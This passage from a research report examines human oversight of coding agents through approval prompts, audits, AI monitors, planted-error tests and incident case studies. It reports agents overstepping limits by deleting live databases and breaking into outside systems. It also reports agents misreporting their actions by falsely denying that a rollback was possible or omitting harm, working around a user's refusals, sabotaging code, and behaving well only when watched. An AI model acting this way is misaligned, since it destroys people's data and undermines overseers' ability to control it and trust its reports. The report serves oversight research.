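When developers ran agents from the command line, 39% of damaging episodes affected the wider project or outside systems, compared with 14% when they ran agents inside a code editor. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the command line itself may not be the cause. The difference does fit the earlier point that a person reviewing only code will miss some of the harm.

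### When the agent asks

An agent can create its own checkpoint by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

Asking a person to choose between approaches works like a small plan approval in the middle of a task. It could fill the gap in the shop's original plan. When the database rejects the new rule, the agent could ask whether to delete the duplicate charges or mark them as awaiting a refund, and anyone in the accounts department could answer in seconds.

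The evidence conflicts on how often agents ask for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code did so more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with Claude Code asking questions in only about 3% of its turns. Anthropic's sample of 500,000 sessions is much larger and covers all kinds of users, while Baumann and colleagues studied open-source developers who chose to publish their work. The two groups of users may have given the agent different tasks, or the researchers may have counted questions differently.

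How often an agent asks matters less than whether it asks at the right time. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide when to ask often miss necessary questions. The paper's method collects many possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change what the code does. Using the same model, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did.

Even a better method of asking questions depends on a person or program recognising that there is a choice to make. An agent that classifies duplicate rows as rubbish may delete them without asking. Questions can therefore reduce misunderstandings, but they can't replace a required approval before the agent deletes live data.

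### Harm in flagged sessions

Few records compare how much harm gets through under different kinds of supervision. The main exception is Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

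A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a live database.

Users chose their own mode, so manual approval could look worse than it is if they chose it for riskier work, or better if more careful users chose it.

Grading only flagged sessions is also a problem because the result depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. The invented figures below show how equally safe modes could produce the published percentages.

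| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged in total | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Auto mode sessions might attract more false alarms because the agent works for longer without stopping, so it has more chances to do something that looks suspicious. It also has more chances to do real harm, which could equally make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many sessions it graded and flagged in each mode. Without the number graded, it is also hard to rule out chance. With about 200 sessions in each group, a gap of this size would only just pass a standard significance test.

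The grading may favour auto mode too. The model that graded these sessions had to judge whether the user had agreed to an action, and auto mode's classifier made most of its mistakes on that same judgment. If the grader made the same mistakes, it would have recorded some of auto mode's failures as harm the user had asked for.

The gap is also much smaller than we would expect from the controlled experiment, in which people missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. Here, serious harm was 2.6 times as high with manual approval as with auto mode. Developers may catch more in their own projects than paid testers do, or auto mode may miss a larger share of real dangers than of dangerous test commands. The comparison supports auto mode but is weak evidence of the size of its advantage.

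### What developers say they check

Usage records can't show whether someone read a prompt before approving it, so researchers have asked developers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 64 of them (61%) also said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who reviewed code less carefully, 67% said they did this.

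The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference. If the true figure for less careful reviewers is 67%, the figure for careful ones could be from about 45% to 74%. The measure is also broad. It counts someone who approves only internet access without close review the same as someone who approves everything that way. About 36% often approved access to the internet or outside tools without close review, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought may be sensible.

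People who knew about security or privacy problems with agents were no more careful. Of those who knew of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may lead to incidents that people then know about, so the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it does suggest that warning developers about past incidents will not be enough to make them review actions closely.

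The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the approval prompts they still received, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

In the survey, how much freedom an agent got depended more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. If a team lets each developer set permissions, its most dangerous work may therefore get whatever level of checking that developer prefers. A shared rule for live databases would avoid this.

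The survey has the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and its participants were volunteers. The researchers also discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 responses, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

Salerno and colleagues asked more directly about permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people who used agents for software work, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Around 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, where extra attention should do the most good.

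Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to let an agent read than make changes. This makes sense for ordinary files, but letting an agent read a payment key makes it possible for the agent to leak it. Most people recognized this danger, and 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. However, a prompt asking for permission to read a file may not show that the file contains a password.

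Refusing a request may not be enough to control an agent either. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that the agent had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting them. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they object to one action or to the whole approach.

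### Plans and tests as stand-ins

Developers also use plans and test results to avoid checking other things. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before starting the agent, worked out a plan with it, watched it occasionally, and reviewed the result.

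Several developers treated the plan as a reliable description of what the agent then did. One read the plan and the result but said, "I don't care what it does in between." This weakens the case for relying on plan approval. Reading the plan carefully can improve it, but if doing so makes people stop checking the agent's actions, they will miss anything the agent adds later, such as the deletion at the online shop.

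Other developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which would let through any defect the tests didn't catch. When developers didn't know a programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent, so it got the least scrutiny where they were least able to spot a mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that these developers rarely watched their agents because the tasks they assigned were small and finished quickly. Agents now run for much longer, so these habits may have changed. Some developers also found it hard to correct an agent partway through a task. One preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which works only if the agent hasn't done anything irreversible.

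### Where the records and the answers agree

Most developers can accurately say that they intervene in an agent's work even if they leave it alone nearly all the time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of those who answered Salerno and colleagues said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. In logs, developers interrupted fewer than one turn in ten. These findings are compatible because someone who interrupts 5% of turns, independently each time, has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns.

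Nearly half of the people in one survey said they read permission requests carefully, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different people in different settings, and someone can read a command without understanding it. Still, asking people how careful they are can't replace testing them with planted prompts.

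Records and self-reports agree better on what people correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Most of the objections that Tang and colleagues found were similarly about broken instructions, misunderstandings and false reports of success. These figures show that developers get most of their practice in keeping an agent on task. Dangerous commands are rarer than misunderstandings, so the figures aren't evidence that people are worse at stopping them.

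Developers want agents to pause at some of the same points. When Wu and colleagues asked where, 65% chose changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Pausing before irreversible actions need not require many prompts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A model made that estimate from limited context, and the share will differ between teams. At that rate, a developer prompted only before irreversible actions, instead of before every action, would see about one prompt per 125 actions and have far more time to read each one.

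Few developers report reviewing their agents' actions afterwards. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, while 58% of those in the survey by Salerno and colleagues wanted persistent records or audit logs. Claude Code's session files already contain much of this information, but someone has to read them or use a program to search them for the few commands that matter.

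## Audits after the fact

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. An audit comes too late to stop an action, but the auditor may still be able to repair a fault, estimate how often such faults occur, or change the agent, its permissions or its instructions to prevent a repeat.

### What survives an irreversible loss

If the online shop has no backup of its deleted charges, it can restore only those it can rebuild from the card company's records. But the auditor can still search other sessions for commands run on the live database, and the shop can take away the agent's access.

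OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. The company had told an internal model to post some research results only to Slack, but the model also followed a public contest's instructions and opened a pull request on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. OpenAI could no longer keep the result private, but it paused the model, wrote new tests based on this and other failures, retrained the model, added a monitor and then restored limited access.

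Lessons from an audit help only by preventing harm in later sessions, and a company that has lost all its customers' records may not run many more. For the worst losses, auditors should therefore look for the steps that come before them. Suppose the agent connects to the live database unnecessarily in 2% of sessions, and one in a hundred of those connections ends in a deletion. If auditors notice half of what they look for, auditing 300 random sessions gives them a 95% chance of finding an unnecessary connection but only a 3% chance of finding a deletion. Once they find a connection, the company can remove the agent's access before it loses any records.

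### Monitors that read every session

Nobody can read 10,000 sessions a month, so some AI companies have a model read their agents' sessions and pass the suspicious ones to people. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI reported its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of one category of internal activity. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on certain cybersecurity tests, and during one of these, internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. High coverage is therefore not very reassuring if the unmonitored activity includes the most dangerous work.

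OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to cover all internal work in which Astra models use tools, with alerts to people who can stop the work (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The monitor OpenAI added after the pull request incident can also pause a session and ask the user to review it, and the user can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

People often see an alert too late to prevent the first harm. Charnock and colleagues point out that many monitors run after the agent has acted. Delay also lets the same fault recur in later sessions. If 1% of 10,000 monthly sessions contain the fault, more than 20 further cases occur each week that an alert goes unread.

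A team should also check that its fix works. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which its model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged every action the safeguards missed to be low-severity, but one was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, and it did nothing only because it timed out. A team deciding what to fix should grade such an action by the harm it could have done.

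OpenAI also uses replays to compare models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed more. Charnock and colleagues cite tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which access to the agent's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

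Monitors can also produce far more findings than people can read. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), a set of monitors produced 10,453 findings, of which 10,057 came from a single check that fired on every run. Fixed rules then directed people to about 2% of the findings. At five minutes per finding, that cuts the reading from about 870 hours to 17. Another 23 findings, all critical, came from a check that compared runs, so an auditor reading one session at a time could easily have missed them.

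Investigating a serious incident takes much more work. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face break-in, instead of the two they had planned. They had about 1,300 session transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse. They gave much of this work to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 and were often unreliable. The transcripts were also missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation.

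Outside auditors also depend on the companies' cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared information about the agents they used internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations very hard to stop. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. Readers therefore can't be sure the published findings are typical of what the auditors saw.

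### Choices the agent didn't mention

An agent can finish its task without mentioning the decision its user most needed to know about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could find such decisions. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has 300 software cases, including 100 in which a real user had objected to something the agent did. Each model received the session up to that point and had to name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation, citing one or two log entries as evidence. In one example, an agent that is cleaning up deletes saved data the user wanted to keep.

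Given the raw log, the models cited at least one correct entry in 34% to 55% of these sessions. When a program first grouped the log by task, placing each request beside the actions and replies that followed, the models did so in 37% to 61%.

The monitors had been told that each of these sessions contained a decision worth raising. In a harder test, Sun and colleagues gave three of the models 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without, and asked whether there was anything the user needed to hear about.

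| Model and log | Flagged when the user needed to know | Flagged when the user didn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw log | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, grouped log | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, raw log | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, grouped log | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, raw log | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3, grouped log | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna found nearly all the important decisions by flagging nearly everything. GLM-5.3 with a grouped log was best at telling important decisions from the rest, but it still missed almost half of the important ones. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions contained a decision the user needs to know about, GLM-5.3 with the grouped log would flag 27 of them and 152 other sessions, so about one alert in seven would be worth reading. With the raw log, about one in sixteen would be.

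Across the same three models, the share of sessions with a correct citation fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. Grouping the log raised the share in the longest third to 53%. People are also unlikely to read a very long log in full, so a team may want to split long tasks into shorter sessions that are easier to audit.

Another 100 cases tested whether models could find silent defects. Each case contained a program with five planted changes that contradicted its documentation but passed the existing tests. When given grouped evidence, the models scored from 0.16 to 0.73 out of 1 for describing the changes, even though they had been told there were exactly five.

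The results for real sessions may understate what the monitors can do, because a model could have named a different decision that also mattered. But the benchmark doesn't test for decisions that nobody noticed, since users couldn't object to them. Models released since then may do better. For now, these monitors look useful for deciding which sessions to read first, but a team shouldn't treat an unflagged session as safe.

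### Sessions no monitor flagged

If auditors read only flagged sessions, they learn how often the monitor raises a false alarm but not how much it misses. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of a company's 10,000 monthly sessions, and auditors read a random 100 of the flagged sessions and a random 300 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 200 | 9,800 |
| Audited | 100 | 300 |
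| Faulty among those audited | 50 | 3 |
| Estimated faulty sessions | 100 | 98 |

The monitor therefore catches only about half of the faulty sessions. Someone who read only the flagged ones would have estimated 100 faulty sessions a month instead of 198. The estimate of 198 is rough because the audit found only three faults among the unflagged sessions. The true number there could be anywhere from about 20 to 280, which would put the monitor's catch rate between 26% and 83%. The team may still learn from those three faults what kind of problem its monitor misses.

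The auditors also have to weight the two groups correctly. They found 53 faults in 400 audits, or 13%, but only about 2% of all sessions are faulty. A team needs the same correction whenever it samples dangerous work more heavily, as some AI labs do, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

A purely random sample contains too few faults to test a monitor well. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two. If the monitor misses one of them, its measured catch rate falls from 100% to 50%. Jarmak suggests testing on equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, such as 40 of each, then reweighting the results. A team could collect the defective items from past audits.

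Records of ordinary sessions can also help a team predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying past conversations with a new model before its release. Of 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, the replays predicted the direction of change for 12, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts predicted it for 7. OpenAI still considers targeted tests better for rare, severe problems. A company could replay last month's sessions on a copy of its systems before switching models, but it should test separately for problems such as database deletions.

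### Planted errors

All of these estimates assume that auditors notice the faults in the logs they review. A team can check this by copying a few old session logs, adding a realistic fault to each copy and mixing the copies in with the real logs. The auditors know that some faults are planted, but not which ones. The team never adds faults to a live system.

If an auditor finds 12 of 20 planted faults, their catch rate is about 60%, though with so few tests it could be from 36% to 81%. The team can use the catch rate to correct its estimates of how often real faults occur. If the auditor finds three faults in 300 audits, the observed fault rate is 1%, but if they miss 40% of faults, the true rate is closer to 1.7%.

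Planting both easy and difficult faults helps a team tell inattention from lack of knowledge. An auditor who overlooks a plainly labelled command to delete a table probably isn't reading. One who catches it but misses a subtle billing error may need better information or more knowledge of the billing system. As with planted permission prompts, the result applies only to faults like the planted ones, and the catch rate could fall if the team stops planting them.

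The one planted-fault result from people working with coding agents is discouraging. *ParallelPilot* (2026) cites a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that the agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. These developers were working with the agent, not auditing it, so a dedicated auditor might do better. But it is unwise to assume, without testing, that people will act on a monitor's flags.

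Companies test their monitors on known cases more than they test the people who read the alerts. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic tried its training monitor on cases where models had earned high scores without doing the task properly, and it reliably detected about 90% of them. But Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring. Researchers also run control evaluations, which test whether oversight would still work if a model were uncooperative.

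### When people expect an audit

Another benefit of auditing people is that they may behave better when they expect an audit. Benjamin Olken's 2007 paper *Monitoring Corruption* describes a field experiment that measured this effect in more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Some villages learned before building began that government auditors would definitely check their project, while the usual chance was 4%. Engineers later estimated what each road should have cost and compared that with what the village said it had spent.

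Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing money by eight percentage points, or nearly a third. Most of this was probably deterrence, because the villages knew about the audit before they started building. But most of the losses remained, and village officials gave more of the jobs to relatives, perhaps because they thought auditors were less likely to object to that.

Brazil's national government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. In their 2018 paper *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely. Using a model of politicians' behaviour, they attributed most of the fall in corruption to a greater fear of consequences such as prosecution, and much less to voters removing corrupt mayors.

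The two 8s are not comparable, because Olken's is a fall in percentage points when an audit became certain and the Brazilian figure is a relative fall after an earlier audit. In both cases, though, much of the benefit came from people changing what they did because they expected consequences.

An agent would respond similarly only under three conditions. It would have to know about the audit while it was working, from its instructions or training. Its training would also have to make that knowledge affect its actions, since an agent has no salary or career to lose, and its session is usually over before anyone reads the log. Finally, the fault would have to be one it could avoid by deliberately acting differently. A village official knows that they are stealing, but an agent that misunderstands which rows are duplicates will delete the wrong ones whether or not it expects an audit.

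OpenAI reports cases in which models reason about how someone will grade, reward or monitor them. This could lead a model to behave well only when it expects someone to check, in which case audits would make it seem safer than it is.

A team could test for deterrence by telling the agent in a random half of sessions that someone will audit its work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in faulty sessions from 1% to 0.5%, the team would need about 4,700 sessions in each half. Someone would also have to check the outcomes without knowing which half each session came from. Until it has run this test, the team should assume that audits change an agent's behavior only through new instructions, permissions or training.

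Audits may also deter the people who supervise agents from approving work carelessly. If engineers at Bashi AI had expected someone to pick a few approvals each week and ask what they had checked, they might have kept better records and read more of the code.

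## What incident reports show about missed checkpoints

When an agent destroys something important, the owner sometimes publishes an account of what happened. A good account shows when a person last had a chance to prevent the harm, whether there was a checkpoint at that moment, and how much the owner could restore. It can't show how often such losses happen or how often checkpoints prevent them.

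Early reports also contain incorrect details. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to compare 253 incident reports with the most detailed source for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, date or model name. According to one headline, an agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The people involved are therefore the best sources, when their statements are still available.

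### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. According to SFist (2025), he had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

That instruction didn't create the checkpoint it called for, because nothing outside the model blocked a command until Lemkin had seen it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public reports, notes that the agent ran several consequential commands without separate approval for each one.

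The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work" (quoted in LatestLY). A user who believed the agent's claim might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Replit also started work on a planning-only mode, according to Fortune (2025).

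Wang and colleagues tested whether separate databases would have helped. They rebuilt the incident offline as a project whose automated tests used the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its own fix would wipe 1,206 records. Current models wiped the records in about half of their sessions. In a second version, identical except that the tests used a temporary database, none of 15 sessions lost any records.

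In this reconstruction, the destructive command is `make test`, which few people would refuse at a permission prompt. The researchers had to fill gaps in the public record, so the real command may have looked more alarming.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its Cursor coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) gives the founder's account. The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

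Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but admits that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this key could do far more than its job required.

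The accounts also differ on the backups. When Crane wrote his, about 30 hours after the deletion, the backups on the volume seemed to have been deleted too, and PocketOS was using a three-month-old copy. But Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. In the meantime, customers had arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings, so recovering all the data didn't undo all the harm.

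Crane published the agent's written "confession", which lists the safety rules it had broken, but this is weak evidence of why the agent acted. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, so a full confession from another model may not be reliable either. The request itself is better evidence, and it shows that Railway deleted the volume without asking anyone to confirm.

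### An owner who was watching

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev lost a live system even though he was watching the agent. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes how he was moving a website with Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems. Terraform records what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev's state file was on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked the agent about it and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

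Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old state file across so the agent could compare the two. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live platform for Grigorev's online courses. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it continue. The command destroyed the platform's database, database snapshots, network and servers. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

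Fortune (2026) identifies the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That explains the duplicates, but Grigorev's own account shows a later chance to prevent the deletion. Terraform can list everything it is about to destroy, and it normally waits for the user to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips that confirmation. The list would have included the course database, which Grigorev would surely have recognised. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs every destructive command personally.

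### Live data that looked temporary

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent used a toolkit called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. The comparison uses a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties first, but the agent supplied the live database's address instead.

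Prisma reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and two disappeared completely. The episode took about ten minutes. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done, and the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds as if it only compares things. To know to refuse it, a person would have needed to understand what Prisma does to a shadow database and recognise the address. Prisma describes another case in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the live database. It also says that agents often bypass warnings, and that a warning may name the option that skips it.

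A developer reported that Claude Code made a similar mistake in September 2026, deleting 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained Windows junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside another one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the links as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The agent also damaged the project's history beyond recovery, and other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

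The developer has since deleted the post, so this is the least certain of these cases. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second. Someone who noticed immediately and took ten seconds to stop it would still have lost about 4,700 files.

### A disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage in Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon denies that AI was the cause and blames access rights that somebody had set up wrongly. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

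The two versions are compatible, since an agent may have taken the action and a person may have given it too much access. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports an Amazon spokesperson's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. A press summary, Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. If so, a permission mistake let the agent bypass an existing checkpoint. Amazon doesn't confirm this detail, but it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

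### Harm that surfaced later

Some failures are harder to notice than a missing database. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, read public complaints about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud systems for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month without checking the size of the data or warning about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for something that should have cost about $30.

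A plan that listed prices would probably have prevented this. Without one, checking the first month's bill could still have saved about $2,000. An audit would have been almost as good as approval here, because the loss grew slowly and stopped as soon as someone noticed.

Al Hasan and Biswas don't mention a merge review in this case. The clearest example of a harmful change that passed merge review is the faulty redirect at Vercel, which a person approved and the company later had to roll back. The shortage of well-documented examples is poor evidence that such faults are rare, because programmers in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment failed to fix most of the silent defects they were given, and a company that finds one a month after merging usually just fixes it without publishing a report.

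### Stopped in time

Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- During a long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.
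- An agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data tried to grant full control of the account.

An automated check caught all three. Each time, the agent then found a safer way or asked the user. Anthropic chose these examples for its product announcement and doesn't report how many harmful actions got past the same check.

People have also stopped agents when they could see something that didn't fit the task. Grigorev cancelled Terraform's first command, and a reviewer at Anthropic blocked the fix that one agent had asked another to push. But the next proposal from Grigorev's agent sounded sensible, and it did far more damage.

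### The cases by checkpoint

| Checkpoint | Case | What happened at the checkpoint | Speed of the harm | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Oversized cloud database | Nobody checked the price | Six months | No refund reported |
| Action approval | Replit | Lemkin asked to see changes first, but nothing enforced it | Not known | The data |
| Action approval | PocketOS | Railway asked for no confirmation | 9 seconds | The data, within about three days |
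| Action approval | Grigorev's course platform | Grigorev saw the proposal and let it run | About an hour after work began | The data, after 24 hours |
| Action approval | Live database used as scratch space | The agent could run commands freely | About 10 minutes | Most of the data |
| Action approval | 48,218 files | Not known | 103 seconds | Not the project's history |
| Merge review | Vercel's redirect | A person approved the change | Not known | The earlier version |
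| Release gate | Amazon Cost Explorer | Excess access may have let the agent around it | 13 hours, according to the press | The service |
| Machine check | Three cases at Anthropic | Auto mode blocked the action | No harm | Nothing to restore |

### What a person could have caught

Grigorev's case is the clearest example of a loss that a person could have prevented, because Grigorev was there, knew which systems were live and had time to read a list. The case of the $375 database is similar, since most people can tell when a price is too high for a small job.

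It is less clear whether a permission prompt would have helped in the PocketOS incident. The prompt would have shown the word `volumeDelete`, and a careful person might have asked why a login problem required deleting a disk. But it would have identified the disk only by a long code, so someone who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved the deletion.

In the other deletions, a person would probably have learned very little from the command alone. Someone asked to approve `make test` or `prisma migrate diff` would see no sign that anything would be deleted, and someone asked to approve clearing a test folder couldn't tell from the command that the folder links to live files.

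A larger collection suggests that people more often turn off the prompts than misread them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including attacks that researchers had demonstrated and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do; some reports involved both. These counts don't show that prompts work, because nobody knows how many people use agents with and without them.

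Wang and colleagues tested an ideal approver, a simulated user who approved only actions that the task had asked for. With this approver, five models caused no harm in 135 sessions. A real person would do worse, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, also completed a smaller share of its tasks with the simulated approver (26%) than with no defence (40%), though the two sets of tasks weren't the same.

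Repeating an instruction is a poor substitute for a checkpoint. Wang and colleagues tested each model on the rebuilt incidents it had repeated most often, in which it had caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Restating the rule in the user's message lowered that rate only to between 67% and 80%. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests delete the live database", worked better, reducing harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the other models. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a team that knows its tests use the live database should change the tests.

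### Permissions, backups and deletion delays

Narrower permissions would have prevented several of these losses without relying on a person to notice a problem. PocketOS needed its key only to change web addresses, but the key could also delete disks. The agent working on the personal website could have used a copy of the database, or a read-only account on the live one.

Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In 23, the main cause was that the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database, and in 21 it was that the agent had authority that nothing checked. When the researchers rebuilt sessions to test safeguards, harm still occurred in 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%) with limits outside the model, such as restricted keys, spending caps and lists of permitted actions. It occurred in 26 of 198 (13%) with instructions,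 labels and similar measures. The two groups covered different incidents, so the comparison is rough. When the researchers disguised a forbidden action, harm occurred in 28% of sessions with outside limits, but an agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to disguise it.

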